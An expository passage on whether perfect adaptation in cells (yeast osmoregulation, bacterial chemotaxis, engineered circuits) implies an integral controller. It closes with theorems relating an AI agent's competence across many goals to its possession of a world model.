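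Muzzey and colleagues eliminated further layouts by measuring the area under the Hog1 curve. In the numerical loop, the accumulated error equals the step size divided by k. In yeast, the area under the Hog1 curve also grew in proportion to the shock, although the peak levelled off at high salt. The levelling off matters because a completely linear system would show this proportionality anyway. If both D and G integrated, the shock should instead be proportional to the area accumulated a second time, and it was not. They concluded that exactly one of the two integrates, which left eight layouts.

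In cells with little Pbs2, the area was also proportional to the shock, but with a different slope. The simplest loop, in which the integrator accumulates Hog1 activity, doesn't predict this difference, because weakening the signal before Hog1 would leave the area unchanged. Muzzey and colleagues point out that the different slope doesn't affect their argument from proportionality. However, it suggests that Hog1 in the nucleus may not be an exact measure of the integrator's input.

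They had to intervene inside the loop to tell whether D or G was the integrator. They altered Hog1 so that a drug could switch off its enzyme activity, and subtracted the drug's effect on unshocked cells. Hog1 no longer returned to its starting level after a shock when the drug was present. This result favours D, because if G were the integrator, the routes in I could still have driven G until turgor recovered. Mutants that kept a little of Hog1's enzyme activity still adapted perfectly, as the numerical loop does when k is small.

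Cells also adapted without making new proteins, so slow gene activation can't be the essential step. Measurements suggested that Hog1's enzyme activity increases glycerol synthesis and does not control glycerol leakage.

Finally, Muzzey and colleagues steadily increased the salt concentration, and neither cell volume nor nuclear Hog1 adapted perfectly. They therefore rejected two or more integrators in series. This test cannot distinguish several integrating reactions in parallel from a single one, so they described the system as having one "effective" integrator.

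This inference is more ambitious than the one about *E. coli*, because no accepted equations already showed the integrator. It narrowed the search to one part of the loop but did not identify a molecule. Muzzey and colleagues suggested that Hog1 acts through an unknown interaction with other proteins.

### The rival explanation

*Ultrasensitive Negative Feedback Control* (Montefusco, Akman and colleagues, 2016) explained yeast's adaptation without assuming an integrator in the Hog1 pathway. The model relies on ultrasensitivity, in which a small change in input over a narrow range causes a large change in output. Biologists had found or suggested this property in several parts of the pathway.

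A steep switch can make a controller without memory look as if it adapts perfectly. In the numerical loop, replace the controller with

u = 10 + 8 tanh(50(10 − y))

where tanh is a smooth switch that goes from −1 to 1. When d drops to −4, y settles at 9.989. The remaining error is about 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the first section's proportional controller, and few biological instruments could detect it. The switch can only add 8 units to the action, however, so it fails once d falls much below −8, whereas z can keep rising. Montefusco and colleagues connect their model with sliding mode control, an engineering method that uses switching of this kind.

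They fitted the model to Muzzey and colleagues' measurements of volume and Hog1 after steps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 moles of salt per litre, and reported an excellent fit. They adjusted the controller's settings and the main physical constants, and fixed the other parameters. The fit shows that a switch-like controller can produce the data, though not that yeast has one, so the step responses alone no longer single out an integrator that accumulates Hog1 activity.

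The two explanations have more in common than their names suggest. In the rival model, the amount of glycerol changes at the rate

production − leakage

and the channel through which glycerol leaks closes when turgor is low. With the channel almost shut, glycerol itself behaves like an integrator. Muzzey and colleagues place the accumulation earlier, in whatever Hog1 does to increase the rate of synthesis. Montefusco and colleagues let Hog1 set the rate of synthesis directly, and the product accumulates.

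It is therefore doubtful that a ramp, in which salt rises steadily, can distinguish the integrator model from its rival. During a ramp the cell needs more and more glycerol. In the rival model, it must keep producing glycerol, which requires some continued Hog1 activity. The integrator model also requires continued Hog1 activity, because the rate of synthesis has to keep rising. Switching off Hog1's enzyme activity would impair adaptation in both models.

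A more direct test would be to hold Hog1's activity constant and measure the rate of glycerol synthesis. This would open the loop and isolate the disputed part. If the steps in D integrate Hog1's activity, the rate should keep climbing, just as z climbs at 0.25 per unit of time if y stays at 9. If Hog1 acts through a switch, the rate should settle.

*Modelling reveals novel roles of two parallel signalling pathways and homeostatic feedbacks* also used a large body of data to fit many candidate models of yeast's adaptation, 192 in all, and selected the best. In that model, adaptation comes mainly from a fast increase in glycerol production that depends on Hog1 but not on new gene activity, which agrees with Muzzey and colleagues. But gene activity then maintains the higher production while Hog1 activity is low, a role that their account does not need.

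Later writers have sometimes treated the question as settled. *Nonlinear feedback drives homeostatic plasticity in H2O2 stress response* lists both bacterial chemotaxis and the yeast response as perfectly adapting systems based on integral feedback. The evidence is stronger for chemotaxis in *E. coli*, where biologists can point to the methylation reactions as the integrator. In yeast, they have identified only a part of the loop that probably contains an integrator, and a competing model places the accumulation elsewhere.

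### Tests that separate the candidates

In a 2025 article, Sontag proposes that experimenters look for "dynamic phenotypes", features of how a system responds over time to well-chosen stimuli. Many tests for these features need no measurements inside the cell. Each test can rule out a class of circuits, whatever the values of the circuits' constants.

The simplest test uses a stimulus that only rises. If every route from the stimulus to the output pushes the output up, and there is no negative feedback, the output can only rise too. Sontag applies this to a gene in the tuberculosis bacterium. Biologists had proposed a control circuit in which all the routes push the gene's activity in the same direction. But when an experiment removed oxygen over three days, the gene's activity rose and then fell while the protein controlling it only increased, so the proposed circuit must be incomplete or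 wrong.

Fold-change detection is a more selective phenotype than perfect adaptation. A system shows it if its whole response, including size and timing, depends only on the ratio by which the stimulus changes. Steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 must therefore produce the same response curve. Perfect adaptation requires only that the two curves settle at the same level.

The following table compares four circuits from earlier sections with a nonlinear feedback loop:

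dx/dt = x(y − 1)

dy/dt = d/x − y

In this loop, the logarithm of x accumulates the error. All five circuits adapt perfectly to steps. The last column shows what happens to the resting output if the controlling variable (z in the first row, x in the others) acts on y 10% more weakly.

| Circuit | Error during a long steady ramp | Largest rise in y for a step from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 4 | Resting y after the link weakens |
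|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical integral loop | Constant | 0.74, 1.47 | Unchanged |
| Linear feedforward | Constant | 0.37, 0.74 | Varies with d |
| Sniffer, where x speeds up the removal of y | Fades | 0.31, 0.42 | New value, the same for every d |
| Feedforward through d/x | Fades | 0.28, 0.28 | New value, the same for every d |
| Nonlinear integral feedback | Fades | 0.46, 0.46 | Unchanged |

Fold-change detection excludes the first three circuits. The linear ones fail because doubling the step always doubles their response. The sniffer fails because doubling d and x speeds up the changes in y but not in x, so the peak is higher. The last two circuits pass because multiplying both d and x by the same number leaves their equations for y unchanged. Only one of them has feedback wiring, so fold-change detection can't show whether a circuit has feedback either. Weakening the link distinguishes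 the two, but the experimenter has to know where the link is.

The *E. coli* model predicts fold-change detection, since doubling u and adding (ln 2)/γ to m leaves the activity unchanged. Experimenters later confirmed this prediction. Sontag reports that they let cells adapt to different background concentrations, then varied the attractant by the same ratios around each one. The responses matched in size and shape over more than a tenfold range of backgrounds. In another experiment, swimming cells spread out almost identically along three gradients that had the same relative steepness but middle concentrations differing by a factor of about 13. These results support the model more strongly than adaptation alone does, because many adapting circuits would have failed the tests.

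A failed prediction can be just as useful. Experimenters found that the amoeba *Dictyostelium* adapts almost perfectly over a wide range of a chemical signal, and they chose a feedforward model because it fitted best. Sontag and his colleagues showed that the fitted model also predicts fold-change detection when the signal is strong enough. The experimenters told Sontag that doubling the signal had not produced matching responses in the relevant ranges. The model's structure or its constants were therefore wrong, even though it reproduced the adaptation data.

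Repeated stimuli can reveal feedback. Under mild conditions, a feedforward circuit that receives regular pulses settles into a response with the same period. Sontag concludes that a system must contain negative feedback if it adapts to steady stimuli but responds to regular pulses with a period several times longer than theirs. He applies this to an odour-sensing neuron in the worm *C. elegans*. When pulses of odour came every 39 seconds, the neuron responded with the same period. With pulses every 20 seconds, one recording showed a rhythm of about 200 seconds, which feedforward circuits alone can't explain.

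This test can reveal feedback but cannot rule it out. Stable linear systems always follow the period of the stimulus, so the numerical loop would look like a feedforward circuit. Many nonlinear feedback loops would too, at least at the periods an experimenter tries.

In engineered cells, experimenters can check an inferred mechanism against wiring they chose themselves. Sontag describes gene circuits carried on plasmids, small rings of DNA whose number varies from cell to cell. The number of plasmids is the disturbance and the amount of a fluorescent protein is the output. In one design, a protein made together with the fluorescent one represses the gene for both, which is negative feedback without an integrator. With stronger repression, the output still rose with the number of plasmids, but roughly as the square root of that number instead of nearly in proportion to it.

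In a feedforward design, the same plasmid also produces a small RNA that reduces the output. The simplified equations for this circuit give

y = Vu/(1 + Ku)

where u is the number of plasmids and V and K are constants. For large u, the output levels off at V/K, and measurements of about 200,000 cells per condition showed this levelling off. The circuit that came closer to perfect adaptation was therefore the one without feedback. An observer who had only those measurements, and took adaptation as proof of a feedback loop, would have chosen the wrong design.

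## Does selection for adaptation produce exact integrators?

If a biologist found a cell that seemed to adapt perfectly but had no integrator in any coordinates, the theorems in the earlier sections would still hold, but one of their assumptions would be false for that cell. The first assumption to doubt would be exact adaptation, because it is not obvious why natural selection would produce it. Whether evolved systems contain integrators is therefore an empirical question that depends on how well they adapt and on what selection has favoured.

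An organism may need only an approximate return. Suppose a cell with the chemistry of the numerical loop does equally well as long as y stays between 9 and 11. If d never moves by more than 1 unit, the cell needs no controller. If d can drop to −4, a proportional controller with a gain of 3 is enough because y settles at 9. The integral loop from the first section would do worse, since y falls to about 7 before recovering.

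### A leak too small to see

Let the integrator in the numerical loop lose a small fraction m of its stored value per unit of time:

dz/dt = k(10 − y) − mz

If k stays at 0.25 and m is 0.0025, then k/m = 100. At rest dz/dt is zero, so z = 100(10 − y). A proportional controller with the rule u = 100(10 − y) has this same relation between action and error at every moment, so the two controllers settle at the same y for every constant d.

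| Controller | Resting y when d = 0 | Lowest y after d drops to −4 | Final y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integrator | 10.00 | 7.06 | 10.00 |
| Leaky integrator, k/m = 100 | 9.90 | 6.96 | 9.86 |
| Proportional, gain 100 | 9.90 | 9.86 | 9.86 |

In the last two rows, the drop shifts the resting output by 4/101, or about 0.04. No measurement of resting levels, however precise, can distinguish these two controllers, and an imprecise one can't distinguish either from the exact integrator.

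The dip does separate them, but only because one controller is slower. The equation for the leaky integrator can also be written as

dz/dt = m × [100(10 − y) − z]

In this form, z moves towards the proportional controller's action and closes 0.25% of the remaining gap per unit of time, so a leaky integrator is a slow proportional controller. It behaves like an integrator over periods much shorter than 1/m, which is 400 units here, and errors much older than that have almost no effect on its stored value. If an experimenter disconnected it from y and held its input at zero, it would lose half its stored value in about 277 units.

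### Why integrators in cells leak

An exact integrator made from a single kind of molecule usually has to lose that molecule at a rate that doesn't depend on its amount. Modellers generally get this by assuming saturation. *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers* explains this with proteases, the enzymes that break down proteins. If there is far more protein than the protease can handle, the protease works at full capacity and removes a constant amount per minute. If the protease is abundant instead, it removes a constant fraction of the protein per minute, which makes the integrator leaky.

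Growth causes a leak that cannot saturate. As a cell gets bigger, the concentration of everything in it falls by the same fraction unless the cell makes more. Suppose one unit of time in the numerical loop is a minute and the cell doubles its volume every 30 minutes. Then m is (ln 2)/30, or 0.023, and k/m is only 10.8. The resting y is 9.15 when d is 0 and 8.82 when d is −4, a shift of 0.34. Raising k to 2.3 would bring the ratio back to 100 and the shift back to 0.04, but y would then oscillate before settling at its resting value.

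Mairet (2018), in *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level*, shows that without constant-rate degradation, a "forgetting factor" appears in the integral of the error and adaptation is no longer perfect. A single jump in volume is less of a problem than continuous growth, which keeps diluting the controller so that it never finishes recovering. Ruoff, Agafonov and colleagues (2019), in *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations*, simulated several feedback controllers and found that all of them returned the regulated compound precisely to its set point after stepwise changes in volume.

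Engineers who build integrators in cells have to deal with this leak. *A cybergenetic framework for engineering intein-mediated integral feedback control systems* presents the internal model principle as the motivation for the antithetic controller, the pair of mutually annihilating species from the third section. Aoki and colleagues built that controller in living *E. coli* in 2019. *Restoring circadian gene profiles in clock networks using synthetic feedback control* notes that few attempts to build integral controllers in cells had succeeded. It also notes that the original antithetic design assumes the controller species do not degrade.

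Dilution breaks that assumption. If both species dilute at the rate m, their difference obeys

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θy − m(z₁ − z₂)

and is a leaky integrator. With the 30-minute doubling time, fast annihilation and the production rates used before (μ = 2.5, θ = 0.25), a drop of 4 in d again shifts y by about 0.34. Making both production rates ten times faster leaves the intended set point at 10 and reduces the shift to about 0.04. The cell pays for this by making and destroying ten times as many molecules.

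Engineers usually compare such a circuit with an open-loop version without the feedback path. This comparison shows how much the feedback contributes, but not whether the integration is exact. In the numerical loop, y falls by 4 without feedback and by 0.34 with the leaky controller, but a proportional controller with a gain of 10.8 would produce the same large improvement. A working circuit can also show that an integrator is enough for good regulation, which is the converse of what the necessity theorems claim. But because engineers put the integrator there, the circuit is no evidence that other adapting cells have one.

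In the experiments reported in *Robust and tunable signal processing in mammalian cells via engineered covalent modification*, engineered mammalian cells carried the circuit's DNA only temporarily. As the DNA's concentration fell, the enzymes moved out of the saturated range that integral control needs, and regulation got worse.

A cell can also cancel the leak. In a network of genes that regulate one another, each protein is lost at a rate proportional to its amount. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* therefore finds that perfectly adapting feedback circuits of this type need a control protein that activates its own production in proportion to its amount. Production and loss then scale together, as in the self-copying controller in the third section. The match has to be close. If production grew as the 0.9 power of the amount instead, and the amount had to rise tenfold to offset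 a disturbance, the part of the production rate that depends on the output would have to change by 26%, so the output would not return to its set point.

### What near-perfect adaptation still implies

If exact adaptation is rare, a theorem about approximate adaptation is more useful. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extends Sontag's nonlinear theorem to this case. It considers a family of systems whose equations depend smoothly on a number ε, such as the leak m in the loop above. With y measured from its set point, the family adapts approximately if y and its derivatives, up to the order given by the relative degree, eventually stay within some constant multiple of ε from zero. The relative degree is the number of times y must be differentiated before the disturbance appears. Signal detection now means that this relative degree exists and is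 the same for every ε.

Under these assumptions and Sontag's earlier technical conditions, the system contains an approximate internal model. This is a subsystem driven by y that can produce, for each disturbance in the class, a signal that differs from that disturbance by at most a constant multiple of ε. As ε goes to zero, the internal model becomes exact.

In the leaky loop we can see where the accuracy comes from. Rearranging the equation for y gives

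(10 − z) − d = (10 − y) − dy/dt

The left side is the error in estimating d from z, the stored record of the disturbance, by the old rule, d = 10 − z. Once y has settled, dy/dt is zero, so this error equals the regulation error. After the drop with k/m = 100, both errors are 0.14.

The same equation shows why the theorem needs the condition on the derivatives. Suppose d is a very fast wave with amplitude 1, d = sin(100t), and the controller just holds u at 10. The draining quantity reacts too slowly to follow the wave, so y moves by only 0.01. The error is therefore small even though nothing in the system reproduces the wave. However, dy/dt swings by about 1, as much as d itself, so the system doesn't adapt approximately in the theorem's sense.

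The guarantee is limited for an observer who has measured one error in one cell. The theorem does not give the size of the constants that multiply ε, so a 1% error in y does not imply any particular accuracy in the model. The theorem also concerns a family of systems that approaches an exactly adapting one, and a small error does not show that the cell belongs to such a family.

High-gain proportional control can make the error arbitrarily small without an internal model, since y is the only variable in the loop. If the gain is 1/ε, the error shrinks in proportion to ε, and its derivative vanishes once y has settled. This is not a counterexample to the theorem because the equations contain 1/ε, which becomes infinite at ε = 0. Measuring time in shorter units would remove the infinity, but then the effect of d on y would vanish at ε = 0 and signal detection would fail. An experimenter who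 measures a fixed error of 0.04 observes neither limit. The steep switch in the previous section, which had no memory but left an error of only 0.01, creates the same problem.

Andrews and colleagues apply their theorem to receptor methylation in *E. coli*. In the two-variable model from earlier sections, the total B of two receptor pools integrates the output exactly, provided that the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups equally fast from active receptors with and without attractant. If the two rate constants differ by ε, the equation becomes

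dB/dt = y − cεx₂

where x₂ is the pool with attractant and c is a positive constant. The last term is a leak that depends on one pool, and it shifts the resting activity by an amount that vanishes with ε. Incomplete saturation of the enzyme that adds methyl groups has a similar effect. Here the theorem gives a sensible account of an imperfect integrator, but the biologist already had the equations and knew which exact integrator the cell resembled.

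### Searching through every small circuit

Another approach is to generate many circuits, keep those that adapt and see how they work. Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, did this for networks of three enzymes. One enzyme receives the input, one produces the output, and the third can affect either of them. Each enzyme can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, including itself, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wiring patterns, or topologies. According to *A Characterization of Scale Invariant Responses in Enzymatic Networks*, 3,645 of these have no path from input to output. Ma and colleagues tested each of the remaining 16,038 with 10,000 random sets of rate constants, about 160 million circuits in total.

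In most of the simulations the input rose by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20% and then settled within 2% of its original level. The first condition excludes circuits that barely respond. The 2% limit is much looser than the exact return that the theorems assume. The leaky loop in the second section, whose output went from 9.62 to 9.46, would satisfy it.

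None of the 81 two-enzyme networks passed. The eleven simplest successful networks each had three enzymes and three links. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that 395 topologies, about one in forty, adapted robustly. "Robustly" here refers to how many random sets of rate constants worked, which is different from robust perfect adaptation. Every successful topology contained at least one of two cores: a negative feedback loop with a "buffer" node or an incoherent feedforward loop with a "proportioner" node.

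The feedback core contains an integrator only in a limit. Let B be the active fraction of the buffer enzyme and C the output. The output activates B, and a background enzyme deactivates it. With the same saturation constant K for both reactions, which simplifies the model slightly,

dB/dt = k₁C(1 − B)/(1 − B + K) − k₂B/(B + K)

If K is tiny, both fractions are close to 1 and dB/dt is close to k₁C − k₂. B then integrates the error in C, and C must return to k₂/k₁. If K is larger, the resting value of C depends on B, so it changes if B has to move from, say, 0.3 to 0.5 to offset a change in the input.

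| K | Lasting change in C |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 1.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% |

Ma and colleagues found that the successful feedback circuits tended to have small saturation constants, as this calculation suggests. But in this example a circuit with K = 0.01 already passes their test, and making K smaller gives no advantage in the test. The search found circuits that are close to an integrator, and how close depends on the 2% limit.

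In the feedforward core, B must settle in proportion to the enzyme that receives the input, so that B's effect on the output cancels the enzyme's direct effect. This requires the deactivation of B to be far from saturated, so that B disappears at a rate proportional to its amount. The proportioner therefore depends on the kind of loss that would spoil an integrator. No component of this circuit accumulates the error, so any integrator in it would appear only after a change of coordinates, as in the third section.

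Searches like this can miss circuits. The simplest feedback circuits have about twelve rate and saturation constants, so 10,000 random sets are only about as many as a grid with roughly two values per constant. *Beyond data* (2025) notes that such sampling makes it hard to collect a large and representative group of adapting parameter sets. A success is therefore more informative than a failure, because it shows that the topology can adapt, whereas a topology that failed may have needed an unusual combination of constants.

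### Evolving circuits towards adaptation

Evolution improves on what it already has, which could take circuits closer to exact adaptation than random sampling does. In *A case study of evolutionary computation of biochemical adaptation*, François and Siggia (2008) started from random networks of genes and proteins and repeatedly mutated and selected them. A circuit scored well if its output reacted strongly to a step in the input and ended close to where it began. They report that any reasonable way of combining these two measures led to the same adaptive networks. A path of steadily improving fitness always led to perfect adaptation, so a population would not get stuck halfway. François says in *Simulator allows scientists to predict evolution's next best move*, an account published by Rockefeller University, that the simulations went through the same series of mutations every time they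 restarted.

This is the best evidence in favour of exactness. If every improvement in accuracy raises fitness and is within reach of a mutation, selection should keep reducing the error. The strength of selection near perfection is another matter, and it depends on the fitness function. A later article, *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023), gives François and Siggia's function as

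fitness = largest response / (lasting error + ε)

where ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 2023 search used the same form with ε = 0.05. For a circuit with a largest response of 0.8, cutting the lasting error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the score from 8 to 13.3. Cutting it from 0.001 to zero raises the score only from 15.7 to 16.

François and Siggia kept the best 25 of 50 circuits in each generation. Because only the circuits' order matters, a tiny advantage can decide which ones survive. In a natural population, chance deaths and births can easily outweigh such an advantage. The simulations show that evolution can reach perfect adaptation if selection keeps acting on ever smaller errors, but not whether it does so in cells.

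Their procedure converged on two designs for outputs that rise briefly when the signal increases. The 2023 article classes one as a balancing design, in which the signal raises two proteins with opposite effects on the output. In the other, two components bind each other and leave the system together, which resembles antithetic control. The article puts neither design in its class of integral feedback, where a single variable accumulates the error. Selection for adaptation therefore doesn't have to produce an integrator recognisable as a part.

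The 2023 search combined François and Siggia's evolutionary method with the three-node networks of Ma and colleagues. Each node's activity moves towards a target at its own rate, and the target depends on the other two nodes. In the first round, 40 starting topologies evolved into more than 500. All 28 topologies with an average score above 6 contained an incoherent feedforward loop.

Feedback circuits could also score well, but most changed design when mutations could add or remove links. 18 feedback topologies that lacked a suitable feedforward loop evolved almost entirely into circuits that combined feedback and feedforward loops. Circuits that already had the feedforward loop tended to keep it but could lose the feedback loop. Adding the feedforward loop to circuits of the best feedback type raised their scores by 52% on average.

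No single node in these networks can be an exact integrator, because every node's activity decays at a rate proportional to itself. The search also excluded nodes that activate themselves, which rules out the self-copying integrator. The search therefore favored feedforward loops partly because of its equations. The feedback circuits still reached near-perfect adaptation with a leaky integrator, a regulatory node that decayed slowly.

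The equations also affect which circuits count as adaptive. One feedforward type that Ma and colleagues had classified as unable to adapt was among the most successful in the 2023 search. A biologist who uses such a catalogue to infer what is inside a cell also relies on its assumptions about how the cell's enzymes work.

### When a smaller error is not worth having

Both evolutionary searches scored adaptation directly. In a living cell, lasting error is only one of many things that affect survival, and the numerical loop gives some idea of how much it matters. In the exact loop, the dip in y after d drops by 4 adds up to a total shortfall of 16. A leak with k/m = 100 adds a lasting shift of 0.04. If harm were proportional to accumulated shortfall, that shift would take 400 units of time to do as much harm as the dip. In an environment that changes every 50 units, a mutation that made the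 dip shallower would usually help far more than one that fixed the leak.

Mairet makes a biological case for this. In industry, engineers rarely use integral action alone because it is either slow or prone to oscillation, so they add a proportional response to the present error. In the numerical loop, raising k to 2.5 and adding a proportional term with a gain of 4 reduces the dip from 2.9 to 0.7. Mairet argues that *E. coli* does something similar when it takes up ammonium. When the cell has plenty of nitrogen, a protein blocks the existing ammonium transporters within about 30 seconds, and over hours the cell also makes fewer new ones.

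He suggests that evolution favoured this combination because it is fast and avoids making transporters that the cell doesn't need. He also acknowledges that nobody has established how the controlling proteins in his examples degrade, so these systems may not adapt perfectly. His explanation doesn't depend on perfect adaptation, because the advantages he proposes are speed and economy. Frank's *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. I* describes a related tradeoff, in which a system that tracks a changing environment faster tends to be more sensitive to disturbances.

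### Selection for the task

Selection may not act on adaptation at all. *E. coli* has to find food, and biologists regard adaptation as part of how it does so. In *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, Goldstein and Soyer (2008) simulated selection on the whole task of finding food.

Each generation had 1,000 virtual bacteria on a square surface with a stimulus that was strongest at the centre. At every step, a bacterium either swam forward or tumbled. A network of two to five proteins set the chance of tumbling. After 5,000 steps, the program repeatedly drew five bacteria at random and copied the one that had encountered the most stimulus into the next generation, without measuring adaptation at any stage. Some copies had a mutation in the strength of one interaction.

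The virtual bacteria evolved to gather at the source, but they used a different method from *E. coli*. *E. coli* responds to the stimulus by tumbling less and then adapts, whereas the virtual bacteria tumbled more for as long as the stimulus stayed high. This happened in all five runs for each network size, and two proteins were enough to produce it.

Cells that never adapt can still gather in good places because tumbling keeps them where they are. Goldstein and Soyer's simplified analysis ignores the direction cells are already facing. In this analysis, once the population has settled, as many cells swim from one spot to its neighbour as swim back, so the density of cells multiplied by their chance of swimming must be the same in both places. If cells tumble on half their steps in a poor spot and on 90% in a rich one, the rich spot ends up with five times as many cells. Cells can do this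 by responding to the present concentration, without any memory of past ones.

Goldstein and Soyer tested whether adaptation would have been better but was too hard to evolve. They started five more simulations with networks that already adapted much as *E. coli* does, and in all five, fitter networks that didn't adapt replaced them. Under these conditions, selection removed the sub-function that a biologist would have assumed was necessary.

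The conditions were favourable, however, because the stimulus was plentiful, stayed in one place and was never used up. When Goldstein and Soyer varied its strength, its spread and the bacteria's starting points between generations, or made it scarcer by removing the wrap-around edges of the surface, more complicated responses evolved. Several networks adapted partially. One adapted perfectly, but only within a narrow range of background levels, and none adapted over a wide range as *E. coli* does. The model also left out receptors with several methylation sites, so it can't explain why *E. coli* adapts. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* emphasises these limits, and says that pathways that partly reproduced a gradient-climbing response evolved only under special conditions.

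Soyer and Goldstein's follow-up, *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis* (2011), modelled tumbles that take time instead of happening instantly. A simple response to the absolute level of attractant then gave significant chemotaxis when sensitivity was low and cells spent a lot of time tumbling. So the usefulness of adaptation depends on details of movement unrelated to the signalling network.

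Some real bacteria also perform chemotaxis without the *E. coli* design. Goldstein and Soyer cite *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, which adapts slowly or not at all to some persistent stimuli and, when grown with oxygen, tumbles more as attractant increases. Mutant *E. coli* that lack most of the chemotaxis proteins can still move towards attractants, and they too tumble more as the concentration rises. Goldstein and Soyer hypothesize that a by-product of metabolism acts directly on the motor in these mutants.

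The virtual bacteria gather at the source even though their network's output does not return to its earlier level under a constant stimulus. Finding food therefore does not require adaptation here, and an observer who saw only the gathering could not infer that the bacteria contain an integrator. The internal model principle supports only the inference from adaptation to an integrator. To use the theorem, the observer would have to measure the output under a constant stimulus and check for this return.

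## What can be proved about a trained agent's world model from its competence?

People who study AI agents are usually like an observer who has seen the virtual bacteria gather but has not measured their output. They can measure how often an agent reaches its goals, and they want to know whether it has a world model, meaning information from which someone could predict how the environment responds to actions. Several theorems connect an agent's success to its having a world model. They apply when the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, succeeds at many different goals.

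### Why the internal model principle does not carry over

The internal model principle describes a system that has already settled at its set point, but an agent mainly has to get from bad states to good ones. The principle also divides states only into good and bad, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that fails badly.

Noise is another problem because it breaks Wonham's assumption that the controller runs by itself once regulation is perfect. A delivery robot that keeps reacting to traffic fails this condition, however well it does its job. But Thobani's radioactive rock meets the assumptions without doing anything to the waves. Meeting the principle's conditions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for competence.

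One possible revision is to ask what the controller would do next in every state, and to define its model as whatever we can infer about the environment from the answers. The integral controller in the numerical loop always follows dz/dt = 0.25(10 − y). This rule contains neither the disturbance nor the drain rate, and an engineer could attach the same controller to many different systems. We can infer something about the environment only if we also know that the controller works. For example, if it brings y back to 10, then raising z must raise y. A theorem about world models therefore has to assume that the agent succeeds, and we can infer very little from success at only one task.

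### A memory that must serve many purposes

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth, adds a variety of tasks to Conant and Ashby's theorem. In the original proof, the regulator receives the system's state directly, so one that copies its input to its output would count as a model. Wentworth first gives the regulator only some data about the system. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each possible state from the data and used only those probabilities, though it may not have done this calculation.

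Wentworth splits the information into two rounds to get a stronger conclusion. The regulator first receives data about the system and stores something, then receives a second input that specifies which problem it has to solve.

In the numerical loop, for example, suppose a controller observes the loop for a while and works out the drain rate g and the disturbance d. It then loses the recording and receives a target for y, which it must reach with a single fixed action. If the target is always 10, the controller can store just the action that achieves it. If the target might also be 5, the controller has to store something that distinguishes a disturbance of −4 from a drain rate of 1.4, because the two call for the same action at 10 but, as the fourth section showed, different actions at 5. If the recording leaves g and d uncertain, the controller may need to store how likely each combination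 is.

Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal.
2. It has to carry information from the first round to the second.
3. It stores as little as it can without losing optimality.
4. The later problems are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one problem has different best actions.

Under these conditions, the stored information corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the system's states. The regulator may encode those probabilities in any way.

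The conclusion depends heavily on the third condition. Without it, the controller could keep the whole recording and analyse it when the target arrived. Its memory would still contain enough information to work out the probabilities, but would not summarise the recording. Trained networks have limited capacity, but nothing makes them store only the minimum, and their decisions aren't optimal. The post does not say how close to optimal an agent must be for the conclusion to hold approximately.

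### Asking an agent to choose

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that requires neither optimal decisions nor minimal memory. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the transition probabilities for each action in each state are fixed. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, and its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

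The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these sub-goals in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success.

The competence assumption is set by two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 50% of the time.

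To see how such competence reveals a transition probability, consider a crude version of the numerical loop in which y is either 9 or 10. The agent has two buttons. Pressing "feed" when y is 9 raises it to 10 with probability 0.7, and pressing "drain" when y is 10 lowers it to 9. Nothing else has any effect. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 starts the agent at 10 and gives it a choice:

- press feed first, and then, in 100 attempts to feed at 9, reach 10 at most k times
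- press drain first, and then reach 10 more than k times in 100 attempts

The first press commits the agent to one option, so the observer needs to see only that press. When k is small, more than k successes are likely, so a good agent presses drain. As the observer raises k, the agent eventually switches to feed. The chance of more than k successes is 0.55 at k = 69 and 0.46 at k = 70, so an optimal agent switches at 70. The observer divides 70 by 100 and gets 0.7.

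With only 10 attempts the answer would be much less precise, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 makes an optimal agent switch at 7. The answer is also less precise when the agent is imperfect. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, such an agent may press either button at k = 69 and k = 70, so it could switch anywhere from 69 to 71.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of a transition probability P is at most

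√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A question with 100 attempts has depth 201, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first press adds one. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.051, which is looser than the example's error of 0.01 because it has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

An agent can ignore rare events and still satisfy the bound. If feeding worked only once in a thousand attempts, the bound at the same depth would be 0.0035, more than three times that probability. An optimal agent would press feed even at k = 0, and the observer would conclude that feeding never works.

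The observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues call this table a world model. They conclude that an agent cannot become this competent without learning how the environment works, whatever the training method.

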